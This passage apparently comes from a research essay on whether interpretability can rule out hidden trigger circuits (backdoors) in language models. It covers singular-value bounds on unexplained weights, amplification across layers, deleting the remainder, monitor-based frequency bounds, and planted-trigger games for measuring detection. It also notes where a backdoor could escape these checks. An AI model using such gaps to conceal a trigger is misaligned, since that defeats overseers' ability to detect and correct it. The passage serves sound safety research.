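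Olah and colleagues are also hopeful, since they tentatively think researchers can ignore interference weights. Bushnaq and colleagues believe researchers could in principle combine explanations of narrow behaviours until they approach a complete account of a model, but they are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough. Hilton still expects methods that use a model's internals to be necessary in the end, even though they are behind in the experiments. Segerie calls enumerative safety doomed from the start and argues that other ways of studying deception deserve more attention.

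### A bound on what remains

Even if researchers can't show that no trigger circuit exists, an account of the weights could limit how large an unexplained one can be. If the explained parts of a matrix leave a remainder $\Delta$, then for any input $x$, the error from ignoring that remainder is at most

$$\|\Delta x\| \le \sigma_{\max}(\Delta)\,\|x\|.$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}(\Delta)$ is the largest singular value of the remainder, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. The limit applies even to untested inputs, including triggers, so it is more useful than an average error measured on text.

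A small average entry in the remainder does not rule out a trigger mechanism. Suppose the remainder of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains one trigger mechanism that reads a unit direction and writes a unit direction at full strength. Its mean squared entry is 0.00000006. Random noise with the same mean squared entry has a largest singular value of about 0.03, while the trigger mechanism's is 1. For an activation of length 28, the noise can change the output by at most about 0.9, but the trigger mechanism can change it by 28. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their remainder to have a small mean squared size, so bounding its effect on the output would also require measuring its largest singular value for every matrix.

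A limit on the error in one matrix doesn't give a useful limit on the error in the final output, because later layers can amplify it. If each of 32 layers could double the error, the final error could be about 4 billion times the original. Researchers would need to measure how much amplification can actually occur, but measurements on ordinary text might miss the amplification a trigger causes.

They could avoid part of this problem by deleting the remainder instead of proving it harmless. In the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, deleting it raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. They could also delete the subcomponents that are not alive and check how much performance falls. Any trigger circuit that depended on the deleted weights would stop working, even if nobody had discovered it. But deletion would not remove a trigger made from explained parts, or a rare role in a subcomponent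 that also has an ordinary one.

A monitor can also put an upper bound on how often an unexplained behaviour occurs. If the monitor would recognise the behaviour but detects none in $N$ independent tokens, the behaviour's frequency is probably below $3/N$. This could support a claim like the one in Anthropic's sketch, which concerns reasoning that happens often enough to cause a bad outcome. The bound gives little protection against someone who knows a planted trigger and can enter it, or against a behaviour that does serious harm the first time it appears.

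Both kinds of bound depend on how reliably researchers recognise a trigger mechanism when their methods expose one. Researchers can measure this by planting triggers. In Anthropic's sketch, the developer tests its methods on three models trained to misbehave in plausible ways. Methods with a true detection rate of only 37% would still catch all three 5% of the time. To rule out rates below 95% at the same 5% level, the methods would have to catch 59 models out of 59.

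The sketch also includes a game in which one team plants hidden behaviours and another tries to find them without knowing what they are. The planting team has to explain how each behaviour could plausibly arise in training. If it also varied how often the trigger appears in the training text and how strongly its weights affect the output, researchers could measure how rare or weak a trigger has to be before the methods start to miss it. The results would apply only to triggers similar to the planted ones.
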